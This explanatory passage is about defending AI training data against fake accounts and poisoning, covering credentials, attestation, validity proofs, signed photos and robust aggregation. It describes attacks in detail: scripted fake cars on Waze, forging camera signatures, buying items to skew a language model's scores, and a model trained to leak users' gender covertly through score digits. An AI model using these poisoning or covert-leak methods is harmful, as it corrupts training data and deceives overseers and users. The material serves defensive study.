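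A dishonest website can also use its visitors' tokens elsewhere. Phones normally store tokens in advance, and a stored token works once at every site that accepts its issuer. A free games site could collect a token from each of 2,000 visitors, present the tokens to the chatbot company and appear there as 2,000 verified people. Porcelli notes that the copied token counts against the visitor's quota at the second site, so the limit per person still holds, but a company that trains on ratings would still be accepting ratings from fake users.

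Tokens tied to one site would prevent it. A phone can request one when Maria visits a website, but the issuer then learns the time of her visit and could identify her by comparing times with the website. Porcelli therefore makes stored tokens the default. A company that collects ratings might reasonably require tokens tied to its own site and accept the loss of privacy.

The issuer could also try to mark people by signing each person's tokens with a different key. To prevent this, Porcelli has issuers publish their keys in a public list, and phones refuse any other key.

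Neither the site nor the issuer can do much about abuse. The site can end the session, but it can't recognise the person in the next one. The issuer could refuse the person more tokens, but it never sees what anyone does with them. Porcelli concludes that comments, edits and votes need a pseudonym for each site, so that a site can turn someone away without knowing who they are. Most user-generated data that companies train on needs the same, so his tokens are better suited to reading a site than to submitting ratings.

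### Pseudonyms that people can throw away

Porcelli's limit still depends on honest issuers and on each person using only one pseudonym per issuer. If an issuer signs tokens without checking for a PID, the maintainers of the list can remove its key. Removing the key also cancels the issuer's outstanding tokens, so the damage is temporary.

Replaceable pseudonyms are harder to deal with because the wallets' current design uses WebAuthn, the technology behind passkeys, which creates a new random key whenever someone registers. If Maria deletes her pseudonym and registers again, the new one has no mathematical connection to the old, so the issuer finds no tokens recorded under it and signs 30 more. In the example with 1,800 interactions a month, one person who did this 114 times could carry out the attack on Arena without help.

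If Maria's pseudonym were computed from a seed, she could delete it from her phone, but the same seed and the same issuer's address would produce the same pseudonym the next time. The seed would have to belong to her and not to her wallet, since she can have several wallets, but current plans don't connect the pseudonym with the PID at all.

People can have good reasons to use more than one name. Mayrhofer and colleagues give the example of someone who wants separate shopping accounts for family purchases and business orders. In *Privacy Analysis eIDAS* (2024), the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works welcomed draft EU rules meant to stop anyone from tracing a pseudonym back to a legal identity. A pseudonym computed from a secret seed would comply with those rules while still stopping people from collecting new pseudonyms.

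### Proofs from existing identity documents

Porcelli would eventually like to do without the tokens and their issuer. Maria's wallet would prove directly to each website that she has a valid PID and compute a pseudonym from the PID, the site and the epoch. She would have exactly one identity at each site and connect through Tor to hide her internet address.

The signatures already in use were long the obstacle to such proofs. Issuers commonly sign digital documents with ECDSA, which the security chips in phones also use, but earlier anonymous credentials needed other kinds of signature, such as BBS+. Governments would have had to change their systems, and phones would have needed new hardware.

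Frigo and Shelat (2024), in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA*, kept the existing signatures and designed a new proof around them. Normally, Maria would show a website her document, and the website would hash it, check the state's signature and check that the document belongs to her phone. In the new scheme, her phone does these checks itself. It writes them as a long series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit, and proves that her document passes them all without revealing the document. The website never sees the state's signature, which it could otherwise use like a serial number to recognise her.

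ECDSA had been a bottleneck because its arithmetic doesn't suit the shortcuts that make other zero-knowledge proofs fast. With Frigo and Shelat's method, phones produced the proof for one signature in 60 milliseconds and the proof for a standard mobile identity document in 1.2 seconds. Later versions produce the identity document proof in less than a second.

This kind of proof is already used for age checks. According to Google's *An age assurance tool for Europe and beyond*, website visitors can use it on Android to show that they are over 18. Google has named the dating app Bumble as a partner. The company released the code, known as Longfellow, as open source in July 2025 (Stapelberg, 2025, *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*) and has since donated it to a foundation under Linux Foundation Europe (Shelat, 2026, *Our latest Linux Foundation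 Europe donation*).

An age check does not prevent Sybil attacks, because one adult can pass it a thousand times and look like a thousand adults. Porcelli points out that a fully anonymous proof of a PID would have the same flaw and, on its own, would be worse than his tokens, which at least have a quota. To prevent this, the circuit would also have to compute a pseudonym. Mayrhofer and colleagues designed one of their versions for this, using standard hash functions that such circuits can already handle. The Commission's specifications for zero-knowledge proofs do not include pseudonyms.

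The EU's wallets are some way from offering even the anonymous proof. The software library behind the Commission's model wallet includes Longfellow as an option, but the model app doesn't switch it on. The published circuit also has to reveal at least one fact about the holder, so a website that only needs to check that Maria is a person would also have to request some harmless fact about her. Slides from HPI, a German research institute where Lehmann works, explain part of the delay. The wallets are allowed to use only cryptography on an approved list, which doesn't include zero-knowledge proofs, and phones' security hardware doesn't support these proofs.

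### Defining what such a system should guarantee

These systems combine several kinds of cryptography, and the whole could leak names or let people enrol twice even if each part is sound. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) formally defines what a complete system should guarantee. It uses a common method in cryptography, comparing the real system with an imaginary, perfectly trustworthy party that does the whole job and reveals only what it should. The real system is secure if an attacker can do no more against it than against the imaginary party.

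Their imaginary party lets each person appear only once in a given context and prevents anyone from linking that person's appearances across contexts. They construct efficient systems that meet this standard with two kinds of credential. Trusted authorities issue personhood credentials, and individuals issue "relationship credentials" to people they know or have dealt with. A zero-knowledge proof can use both, so Maria could show that she is a distinct person and that several other verified people vouch for her, without naming anyone.

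The relationship credentials could help a company decide how far to trust a new rater, though friends can vouch for a poisoner as easily as for anyone else. The guarantee that nobody appears twice still comes from the authorities, and no proof can correct the error if an authority gives one person two credentials. The work is a preprint without a deployed system. A project at Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust has built a demonstration that uses the same two credential types.

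### Penalties without names

A company may want to punish people for bad contributions without keeping a file on every contributor. The protocols behind PACT, the browser makers' plan to use people's existing accounts, are designed to make this possible. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) argue in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* that Privacy Pass lets a website control access while visitors stay anonymous, but gives it no way to adjust its trust in a visitor over time.

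In MoLE, Maria's newspaper could give her an endorsement, which she would exchange for a credential at the chatbot company. The credential might contain a balance of 100 points that the company can change but can't read. Whenever Maria submits a rating, her phone proves that the balance is above zero, and the company returns a new credential with one point fewer. If the rating is obvious spam, the company can deduct 20. The company doesn't learn which earlier ratings were hers, and she can't start again with the same endorsement because the company accepts each one only once.

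The company has to decide on the penalty during that exchange. Spam is often obvious at once, but the company may discover poisoned data only weeks later, when a model trained on it malfunctions, and by then it can't tell whose credential to penalise. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation*, a University of Maryland dissertation, includes a system called zk-promises for applying such penalties afterwards. That could keep a poisoner out of future datasets, but the company would still need another way to find the poisoner's earlier ratings.

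MoLE doesn't necessarily limit how many endorsements one person can get, either. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) includes an option to use Longfellow proofs with identity documents people already have. Each document yields one nullifier per epoch, but if the document's issuer isn't taking part in MoLE, there is no limit per person. Porcelli objects that the nullifier depends on the epoch and not on the website. If Maria used her document at two websites in the same month, both would see the same nullifier and could link her visits. If the websites shared a list of used nullifiers to enforce a joint limit, she could use only one of the sites that month. Including the website's address in the nullifier's calculation would solve both problems.

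The MoLE documents are early drafts by individuals and have no standing as standards. Schlesinger and colleagues write that the protocols "are not final", and a companion document meant to define some of the cryptography is still incomplete.

The drafts also hide which issuer vouched for a person. A Porcelli token names its issuer, so a token from a national issuer reveals the holder's country. In MoLE, a company learns only that the endorsement came from one of the issuers on its list. This protects Maria, particularly if few people in her country use the chatbot. But if the company discovered in June that one of its twenty issuers had been selling endorsements since January, it couldn't tell which ratings that issuer had vouched for, and would have to either keep the fake ones or throw away five months of data. With tokens that name their issuer, it could discard that issuer's ratings and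 retrain on the rest.

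## Authenticating devices and recorded data

A company can also verify the phone, camera or server that data came from instead of the person who sent it. It then doesn't have to enrol anyone, and learns little about who its users are. This works better for data that an instrument records, such as a photo or a car's speed, than for opinions, because a genuine phone sends whatever rating its owner enters.

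### How a device proves what it is

Device attestation is a signed statement that a genuine device is running approved software. Suppose the chatbot company wants to accept ratings only from its own unmodified app on a real phone. The details vary by manufacturer, but the check works roughly as follows.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a private key in the phone's security chip, which can use the key but has no command for revealing it. The manufacturer also signs a certificate for the matching public key.
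2. Maria installs the company's app. The app creates its own key pair for signing ratings and asks the company's server for a challenge, a random number that the server has never used before.
3. The phone hashes the software it is running. The chip signs a report containing this hash, the challenge and the app's public key.
4. The server checks the manufacturer's certificate and the chip's signature. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent, and that the software's hash is on its approved list.
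5. If everything matches, the server accepts ratings signed with the app's key.

The challenge stops an attacker from recording one good report and sending it a thousand times, and including the app's key in the report stops an attacker from getting a report from a genuine phone and then sending ratings from a laptop. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) uses the same technique with a server. It puts a hash of the server's new public key in the challenge field, so the report ties the key to the software.

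A script on a rented computer fails at step 4 because no manufacturer has certified its key. But the server can't distinguish Maria's taps on the screen from those of a mechanical finger.

### One phone for each identity

If each account needs its own phone, each account costs an attacker as much as a phone. The illustrative attack on Arena needed 2,060 accounts when each could perform 100 actions. At an illustrative $40 per used phone, the attacker would spend $82,400 on phones, compared with $206 on phone verifications at ten cents each.

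But a phone, unlike a phone verification, can be reused after the attack. Some operators run phone farms, racks of cheap phones that one person controls from a computer. If the limit of 100 actions is daily, 69 phones, costing $2,760 in total, can finish the attack in 30 days. The operator can use them against another service the next month. Spread over 20 such jobs, the phones cost each customer about $138.

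The company also has to recognise a phone it has seen before. If the report contains no lasting identifier, an attacker may be able to reinstall the app and make one phone count as several. A per-service pseudonym for the phone would prevent this.

An attacker who extracts a key from a chip can sign reports for phones that don't exist, and so doesn't need a phone for each identity. According to Breckenridge and colleagues, researchers have extracted attestation keys from server hardware by tampering with the connection to its memory, which "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". Chip makers don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks, so Breckenridge and colleagues assume that their hardware sits in a reputable data centre, where attackers can't touch it. A company that accepts ratings from phones can't assume this, because the attacker owns the phones. Phone chips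 may well be harder to break into than the server hardware, but the attacker has unlimited time with them and needs to succeed only once.

The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key once someone notices the theft. If many phones share one key to help keep their owners anonymous, revoking it also locks out the honest owners.

### A traffic jam without cars

Navigation apps estimate traffic from their users' phones, so the apps' operators need to know that the phones are real. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) tested the effect of fake phones on Waze, a navigation app owned by Google that had about 50 million users in 2013.

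Researchers creating fake cars on Waze began with emulators, programs that imitate a complete phone, but a laptop could run only ten at once. They then intercepted the messages between the app and Waze's servers, worked out the commands, and replaced each emulator with a short script. One ordinary server could run 1,000 of these fake cars using 2% of its processor. A program could also register 1,000 accounts in a day.

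In the middle of the night, after checking that no real users were within miles, the team drove the 1,000 cars at 15 miles per hour along an empty highway in Texas. Waze showed a traffic jam after five minutes and kept showing it for the whole hour.

On an empty road, a single fake car was enough. On a road with real drivers, the fake cars had to outnumber them. From a series of tests, Wang and colleagues inferred how Waze combined the speeds of a slow group and a fast group:

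speed = (S_larger × N_larger + S_average × N_smaller) / N

N_larger and N_smaller are the numbers of cars in the two groups, and N is their total. S_larger is the speed of the larger group, and S_average is the average speed of all the cars. If two real cars are travelling at 65 miles per hour, one fake car at 10 lowers the estimate to about 59, but three fake cars at 10 lower it to about 19, well below the 40 at which Waze marked a highway as congested. A plain average would have given 47 and 32. Giving extra weight to the majority probably reduces the effect of a few faulty phones, but it also gives whoever has the most accounts more influence over the estimate.

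Attestation should stop scripts like these, since they have no certified key. Wang and colleagues proposed another defence, which needs no special hardware and relies on the fact that a script can't be physically near another phone. When two phones appear to be near each other, Waze would send one of them a random string to broadcast as the name of a Wi-Fi hotspot, and the other would report the name it picked up. In tests on a highway at about 65 miles per hour, this worked 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart, and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

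Each successful test adds a link to a map of which phones have met. Scripted cars can link only to one another and to real phones the attacker owns, so they form a cluster with few links to everyone else. An algorithm can look for such clusters, much as SybilGuard does in a map of friendships.

The team tested the algorithm only in a simulation, with 10,000 honest users and 1,000 fakes. When all the fakes were connected through one real phone, the algorithm ranked a random fake below a random honest user more than 98% of the time, even if that phone had made 50,000 links with honest users. To reduce this to 50%, which is no better than chance, the attacker needed at least 500 real phones and had to drive them around. In this simulation, the defence therefore required one phone for every two fake users, about half as many as attestation with one account per phone. The researchers had no large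 public record of people's movements, so they had to model the honest users' encounters, and the figure could be quite different in a real city.

### Ninety-nine real phones

Neither defence would have stopped Simon Weckert. In a video that spread in February 2020, the Berlin artist pulled a cart of 99 phones through the city, and Google Maps turned the streets behind him red. Some viewers doubted the video, but Weckert confirmed in an interview for Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) that it was real. According to Digital Trends, the phones were borrowed and rented, and Google Maps rerouted nearby drivers.

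Android Authority also reported that each of his phones had its own SIM card and was running navigation. The phones and the app were genuine, and the phones reported their true position and speed. They would also have passed the Wi-Fi test, because they went past other people's phones. Google mistook a slowly moving group of phones for a line of slow cars.

Weckert found that the jam disappeared if the cart stopped or if one vehicle drove past at normal speed. By the formula that Wang and colleagues inferred for Waze, 99 slow phones would easily have outweighed one car. Google Maps seems to have given that car much more weight. This makes sense because one car at normal speed is good evidence that the road is open, but a single false report of a fast car might then hide a real jam. Google could also count phones that move together as one vehicle, which would help with buses too.

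### Checking a value without seeing it

Range limits are a simpler precaution. A server that can see its users' data can reject a reported car speed of 100,000 kilometres per hour. If users hide their data for privacy, the server needs a validity proof, which shows that a hidden value lies in the allowed range. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017) designed efficient proofs of this kind in *Prio*.

Suppose 1,000 people vote on whether an answer was helpful, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the company needs only the total. In Prio, each phone splits its vote between two or more servers, ideally run by different organisations. All sums are replaced by their remainder after division by a prime number, here 10,007. To vote 1, Maria's phone might send 6,214 to one server and 3,794 to the other, which add up to 10,008 and leave a remainder of 1. The phone picks the first number at random, so neither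 server's share reveals the vote on its own. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and the remainder of the two sums added together is the number of yes votes.

A dishonest voter who should have sent 0 could instead send two shares that add up to 1,000. Neither server would notice, and the total would rise to 1,300, more than the number of voters. To prevent this, each phone has to prove that its vote x satisfies

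x(x − 1) = 0

The votes 0 and 1 both pass. For x = 1,000, the product is 999,000, which leaves a remainder of 8,307, so the servers reject the vote.

The servers can check that x is 0 or 1 without seeing it. When a phone answers many yes-or-no questions at once, it constructs one curve, f, that passes through all its answers, and another, g, that passes through each answer minus one. It also sends shares of a third curve, h, which should be the product of f and g. The servers treat h as zero at every point used for an answer, as it must be if all the answers are 0 or 1. They then choose a random point r and exchange just enough information to test whether f(r) × g(r) = h(r). If any answer is not 0 or 1, f × g and h are different curves that meet at only a few points. The phone could pass the test only if r happened to be one of those points, which is practically impossible with the much larger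 primes that real systems use.

The proof can't stop the dishonest voter from sending a false 1. The total becomes 301, and nothing distinguishes this vote from an honest one. An attacker with 400 fake accounts could add 400 false votes in the same way. A validity proof limits only what each account can contribute, so the company needs another way to limit the number of accounts.

Fake accounts also threaten the privacy of users in such a system. If an attacker blocks every honest voter except Maria and casts 999 fake votes, the attacker can subtract those votes from the published total to find hers. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest keeping a list of registered public keys, such as those of a university's students, and publishing nothing until enough registered voters have sent signed votes. They add that the usual defences against Sybil attacks apply.

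The system also requires some trust in the servers. The votes stay private as long as at least one server is honest, but any dishonest server can corrupt the total.

Prio can also train simple models on hidden data. Its servers can calculate a line of best fit because this requires only sums of the values, their squares and their products. In tests with 12 values per example, five servers around the world processed 1,312 submissions a second, compared with 15,189 without privacy protection. A client took roughly a tenth of a second to prepare a submission.

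### Attestation and range proofs together

Apple and Google used both methods during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their phones could warn people who had been near someone infected, and health authorities wanted to know how many warnings people received. Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes how they collected these figures from users who agreed to take part.

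1. The phone writes its data as a list of zeros and ones, and flips each with a chance of about one in 3,000 to add some uncertainty.
2. It splits the list into two shares and adds a proof that every hidden entry is 0 or 1.
3. It encrypts one share for the health authority and the other for an independent helper organisation.
4. It sends both to a server run by Apple or Google, with an attestation that it is a legitimate device.
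5. That server checks the attestation, removes identifying details such as the internet address, and forwards the shares.
6. The health authority and the helper check the proof together and add the valid shares to their totals.

Apple's or Google's server can therefore check the phone but can't read its data, while the other two servers can add up the data but can't identify which phone sent it. This protects users' privacy very well, but if a phone is later found to have sent false data, nobody can find its report and remove it.

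Geoghegan (2022), who worked at the Internet Security Research Group, a nonprofit partner in the project, believed it was one of the largest uses so far of this kind of joint computation. His *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* reports that faults were hard to find because, by design, corrupted intermediate results look the same as valid ones. Running the helper and the health authority's system on different companies' clouds, so that no one could put the shares back together, also took considerable extra work. Apple and Google shut down exposure notifications in September 2023, according to Wehealth's *Exposure Notifications*, but the project had already led its engineers to start drafting general standards with Mozilla and Cloudflare.

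A company could combine attestation with validity proofs in federated learning. The original version of federated learning gives more weight to phones with more data, so a modified app with fifty examples could report a million. Attestation would show that the phone was running the approved training code, which would count the examples correctly. A validity proof could then show that each number in the phone's update was within set limits. A large model would need a large proof, because Prio's proofs grow in proportion to what they check.

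Even with both checks in place, approved code trains on whatever data is on the phone, so a user who wants a keyboard to suggest a false sentence can type it a hundred times.

### Cameras that sign their pictures

Some cameras contain a private key, sign each photo as they take it and store the signature in a manifest that follows the C2PA standard. In May, Canon (2026) began offering such a system for two of its cameras in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Sony sells photographers a signing licence for $24.99 a year, which covers still photos but not video. The coalition behind the standard suggests that a signature traceable to the device gives some assurance that nobody is using the data to extract secrets from a model.

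A camera's signature can authenticate a photograph only if the camera signs nothing but what its sensor records. Nikon added signing to its Z6 III in firmware released on 27 August 2025, and by 4 September it had confirmed a serious flaw. The photographer Adam Horshack had photographed a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!" with a Z6 III that couldn't sign, then moved the memory card to a Z6 III that could. According to Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service*, he used the second camera's multiple-exposure mode to combine the picture with a blank frame taken with the lens cap on. This produced the original picture with a valid signature, and it passed a public verification tool.

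Horshack then wrote a program that could convert any image to Nikon's raw format, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. He used it to make the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. He never had to extract the key, because Nikon's approved software signed the pictures for him. An attestation report would have correctly shown that the camera was running approved software, but it would not have revealed that the picture was fake.

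Nikon suspended the service and announced that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued, so honest photographers also lost the credentials on their pictures. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes two remaining problems. Cameras could keep signing if their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's cloud, and the available verification tools didn't check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack turned that check on, his forgeries failed verification.

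C2PA lets people validate old pictures after a certificate expires or its issuer revokes it, and trusted timestamps can limit a revocation to pictures signed in a certain period. If someone steals a key in June, for example, pictures from May remain valid. In Nikon's case the flaw had been there from the start, so there was no safe period. A company that trains on signed photos therefore has to recheck for revocations before each training run, since photos that passed earlier may now fail. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) noted that Nikon's service was still off in August 2026.

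A camera can sign a photo of a faked scene even if its software has no flaws. The signature shows that a certain pattern of light reached the sensor, and a monitor can produce that light. An attacker who wants signed photos of riots that never happened can generate the images, display them on a good screen in a dark room and photograph the screen, all without tampering with the camera.

Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* records depth information, which can show that the subject was three-dimensional and not a picture on a screen. That should make forgery slower, because the attacker has to build or stage something. But it doesn't authenticate the caption, which is part of the example when a model is trained on captioned photos. Sony states that its report covers how a photo was made and does not verify whether "what the photo is claimed to show is true". A signed photo of a real death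 cap mushroom, labelled "edible", would pass every check that the camera makes possible.

One camera can also sign ten thousand photos. If the signature identifies the camera, the trainer can at least limit how many photos to accept from any one camera, or judge all its photos as a group.

### Proving what another website showed

Sometimes the most useful evidence about a user is on another company's website. For example, a shop that trains a recommender on reviews of coffee machines might want to know which reviewers have bought one. A reviewer could send a screenshot of her purchases from another retailer, but screenshots are easy to edit. A recording of her encrypted connection to that retailer's website wouldn't prove the purchase either, because her browser and the website share the keys that protect the page, and she could use them to forge a page that looked just as valid.

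Researchers have found two ways round this that don't need the website's cooperation. Town Crier uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of a processor that even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Software inside it logs in for the user, fetches the page and signs the result, and attestation shows which software did this. DECO and later systems, together called zkTLS, don't need special hardware. The user and the party checking the data jointly hold the keys for the connection, so the user can't forge a page alone. A zero-knowledge proof then reveals only the necessary fact, for example that the user bought a coffee machine.

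πCreds, which Breckenridge and colleagues published in June 2026, adds a language model to the Town Crier approach. Maria gives the sealed-off software access to her shopping account. It fetches her purchases, a language model in the same environment reads them, and the software signs the model's conclusion, such as a score for her knowledge of electronics. The shop sees the score and its source but not the purchases. The working prototype runs on Google's cloud, so anyone who relies on its credentials has to trust Google as well as the chip.

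An attacker can't rewrite Amazon's records but can add to them by buying things. Breckenridge and colleagues tested this by having a small model score expertise out of 10 from real purchase histories of 20 items, worth $550 on average, and comparing its scores with those of three leading models. Without an attack, the small model was off by 0.45 points on average. Adding $20 of well-chosen purchases increased this to 1.24 points, and $100 increased it to 1.75. An attacker who could insert any text could move the score as far as they liked for free.

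These figures may underestimate the danger, because the researchers used a fairly simple search and expect that better attacks exist. An attack could also cost less in practice if the attacker can return the goods and the order stays in the history. But the figures may also overstate the danger, because the search pushed scores away from the reference in whichever direction worked, while most attackers would want a higher score.

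The sums are also for people who already had a purchase history. A new fake account has none, so an attacker who had to buy $550 worth of goods for each of 200 accounts would spend $110,000. This expense may be the method's main value against fake users. The method doesn't establish that credentials belong to different people, since someone with two shopping accounts can get two credentials. Breckenridge and colleagues leave that to other systems, such as CanDID, which finds duplicates by comparing identifying details from people's existing accounts.

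Whoever supplies the language model might use it to spy on Maria. Breckenridge and colleagues trained a model to make scores out of 100 end in 0 for women and 5 for men while staying within five points of the original score. Guessing a user's gender from the last digit was then right 55–65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This leak is weak, but it could add up if Maria got many credentials from the same data. A written explanation with each score would help the shop spot manipulation, but it would also give a dishonest supplier far more room to hide information.

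## Limiting each verified person's influence on the model

A credential protects a model only if the training program uses it to limit each person's influence. Suppose a chatbot company verifies 10,001 people. Ten thousand of them submit ten ratings each, and the other uses a script to submit a million. If the company pools the ratings, that one person supplies 91% of the training data, even though every rating carries a valid signature from a verified person. The company has to decide how much one person's data can change the model and enforce that limit each time it trains.

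### An error no method can rule out

El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a limit on how well any such rule can work. Training consists largely of averaging. Each user's data produces a vector, a list of numbers showing which way to adjust each model parameter, and the program averages the vectors of all users. Ideally the average would include only honest users, but the program has no way to identify them.

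Suppose there are N users, f of them are poisoners who may submit anything, and every vector lies in a ball of radius Δ, meaning within distance Δ of a central point. Then no method can guarantee, for every possible set of inputs, a squared error below

f²Δ² / (2(N − f)²)

The proof compares two situations that produce identical data. Suppose ten users score an answer between −1 and 1, and two of them are poisoners. Eight submit −1 and two submit +1. If the two who submitted +1 are the poisoners, the honest average is −1. But those two may be honest, with the poisoners hiding among the other eight. In that case six honest users submitted −1 and two submitted +1, so the honest average is −0.5. A method that receives only the ten numbers has to give the same answer in both situations. The safest answer is −0.75, which is off by 0.25 either way. In general the two honest averages are 2fΔ/(N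 − f) apart, so any answer misses one of them by at least half that distance. (Squaring this gives twice the formula above, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that their bound can be almost doubled.)

The formula squares f, so removing fake users has a large effect. With a million users, 1,000 poisoners and Δ = 1, the formula gives a squared error of about 5 × 10⁻⁷. If nearly all the poisoners were fake accounts and strict enrolment left only ten, it would give about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, or 10,000 times less. The error before squaring would be 100 times smaller.

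El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to grow with the square root of the number of parameters, so it would be around a million for a model with 10¹² parameters. If one user in a thousand is malicious, which they call extremely optimistic, no method can then rule out a squared error of about a million. With ten poisoners in a million users, the figure would be about 100. It is hard to tell how errors of either size would affect the model's behaviour. Spread evenly over 10¹² parameters, a squared error of a million is an error of only 0.001 in each, but an attacker would presumably concentrate it where it did the most harm.

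Plain averaging comes close to the lower bound, although a lower bound alone doesn't guarantee that any method can. If every vector lies in the ball, f poisoners can move the average by at most 2fΔ/N, about twice the unavoidable error. Keeping f small and enforcing Δ therefore provides most of the available protection.

The bound measures error in an average, so it doesn't cover attacks that need only a few samples to plant a backdoor. It also assumes that the honest users' average is the right answer. El-Mhamdi and colleagues themselves object to this assumption, because authentic users post hate speech and misinformation, and disinformation campaigns encourage them by liking and sharing the posts that suit the campaign. The result is useful only while poisoners are a minority, and the researchers warn that this may soon stop being true because generative AI makes fake accounts easier to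 run.

### Honest disagreement gives poisoners cover

Authentication can reduce f but not Δ, which is large because honest people differ. Some people will complete "the greatest tennis player of all time is" with Roger Federer and others with Serena Williams, and collecting more text from each of them won't make them agree. A poisoner who writes a third name therefore looks like another honest person with a different opinion.

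Small samples add to the spread among users' vectors. A vector computed from m of a user's records typically differs from that user's true vector by about σ√(d/m), where σ measures how much single records vary and d is the number of parameters. If someone rates ten answers for a model with billions of parameters, the resulting vector is very noisy.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite several proofs that an honest majority is enough for safe training when honest users all draw their data from the same source and each supplies plenty of it. Those conditions may hold for people labelling pictures of cats, but not for people rating answers about politics. A company could make its users more alike by accepting ratings only from people with similar tastes, but the model would then learn only those tastes.

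They conclude that developers need much better ways to certify the people who supply data. Their gold standard is proof of personhood, and they suggest similar techniques for certifying expertise. They call it "a very dangerous illusion" to hope that a deployed model can be repaired with feedback from users, some of whom may be fake.

### Giving each person one share

The simplest cap treats each person as a single source. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) describes source-based learning, in which the program averages each person's records before combining the results. In the example with the script, this reduces the heavy user's share from 91% to one in 10,001. Security then depends on the proportion of users who are poisoners and no longer on how much data they send.

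Giving each verified person an equal share of the input isn't enough to limit their influence if the values they submit can be arbitrarily large. Hoang proves that in linear regression without defences, a single poisoned record can make training settle on any model the attacker chooses. The attacker calculates how strongly the honest data would pull training away from that model, then submits a record that pulls equally strongly in the opposite direction. Robust aggregation prevents this by limiting the effect of extreme inputs when it combines them.

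The table shows four common rules applied to one parameter. Four honest people propose changes of 1, 2, 2 and 3, which average 2. An attacker proposes 1,000 from either one account or five.

| Rule | One attacking account | Five attacking accounts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain average | 201.6 | 556.4 |
| Clipped mean: reduce anything above 5 to 5, then average | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Trimmed mean: drop the highest and lowest, then average | 2.3 | 572.4 |
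| Median: take the middle value | 2 | 1,000 |

All three robust rules stay close to the honest average when the attacker has one account, but with five accounts the attacker controls the median completely. A trimmed mean that dropped more values would tolerate more attacking accounts, but trimming cannot remove a majority of bad inputs without also removing the good ones. The clipped mean fails gradually, approaching 5 as the attacker adds accounts.

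Real updates have millions of parameters. The program can take the median of each parameter separately, or use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Krum, another popular rule, picks the update closest to its nearest neighbours. All these rules assume that honest participants outnumber the others, but someone who can create accounts freely can add enough fake participants to outnumber the honest ones.

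A similar obstacle arises in elections where people can vote under several names. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) proved in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* that when voters may rank the options in any order, no rule can treat all options alike and also ensure that nobody gains by voting under extra names or by staying away. Some rules meet these conditions if voters' preferences are restricted in certain ways, but a company can't restrict its users' preferences.

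### Large models are harder to protect

Even with an honest majority, robust aggregation may not protect a large model. Hoang proved that, under certain conditions, poisoners can make training stop at a linear model of their choice when

D ≥ 169H² / P²

where D is the number of parameters, H the number of honest records and P the number of poisoned ones. The result covers linear and logistic regression trained with a clipped mean or a geometric median.

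The attack is easy to carry out in linear regression. The poisoners generate ordinary-looking inputs and label each one exactly as their target model would. These records have no error at the target model, so their gradients there are zero. The honest records have nonzero gradients, but with so many parameters these point in nearly perpendicular directions and largely cancel when averaged. The robust average is therefore zero, and training stops at the target model.

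If about one record in a hundred is poisoned, the formula gives a limit of 1.7 million parameters. If authentication cut the poison to one record in 10,000, the limit would rise to 17 billion. In Hoang's experiments on artificial data, two poisoned inputs among 5,002 seriously damaged linear regression with a trimmed mean, so models below the theoretical limit aren't necessarily safe.

This result does not directly apply to a chatbot's reward model, because the proof doesn't cover neural networks and assumes an attacker who can choose the inputs as well as the labels. An attacker who can only give existing answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is far less dangerous by this argument. Grouping records by person probably helps too, because the average of a person's records is a better guide to the right direction than any single record, but Hoang left that as a conjecture.

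### Limiting influence with noise

Differential privacy offers another way to limit what one person can do, although researchers designed it to protect people's data. The program clips each person's contribution and adds random noise, so that the finished model would probably have come out much the same without that person. User-level differential privacy requires, for every set X of possible models,

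P(model in X, with Maria's data) ≤ e^ε × P(model in X, without it) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that the company chooses. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, Maria can make any outcome at most 10.5% more likely than it would have been.

*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) turns this into a guarantee against poisoning. For k users acting together, the factor becomes e^(kε). Suppose that, averaged over the randomness in training, a model gives its preferred label a confidence of F₁ and the next label F₂. With δ = 0, k poisoners can't change the preferred label as long as

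k < ln(F₁/F₂) / (2ε)

For confidences of 90% and 10% and ε = 0.1, the guarantee covers up to ten poisoners, but not eleven. An attacker with 100 accounts, which cost $10 at ten cents each, could in principle make an outcome e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times more likely, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on that attacker's influence.

The same thing happens with verified users if the company applies the guarantee to records instead of people. In an example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, a system has ε = 3 per record and a user repeats something five times, so the factor becomes e¹⁵, more than three million. Protecting whole users requires more noise, and the unavoidable error in a private average grows with both the number of parameters and Δ². For a very large model trained on people who disagree, adding enough noise to strictly limit each person's influence could ruin the model's accuracy.

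### A guarantee for feedback that keeps arriving

Most guarantees against poisoning assume that the attacker prepares all the bad data before training starts. But a company that keeps updating its model from feedback faces attackers who can watch the model change and adjust. For this case, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, proved an upper limit, called a certificate, on the harm such an attacker can do in the long run.

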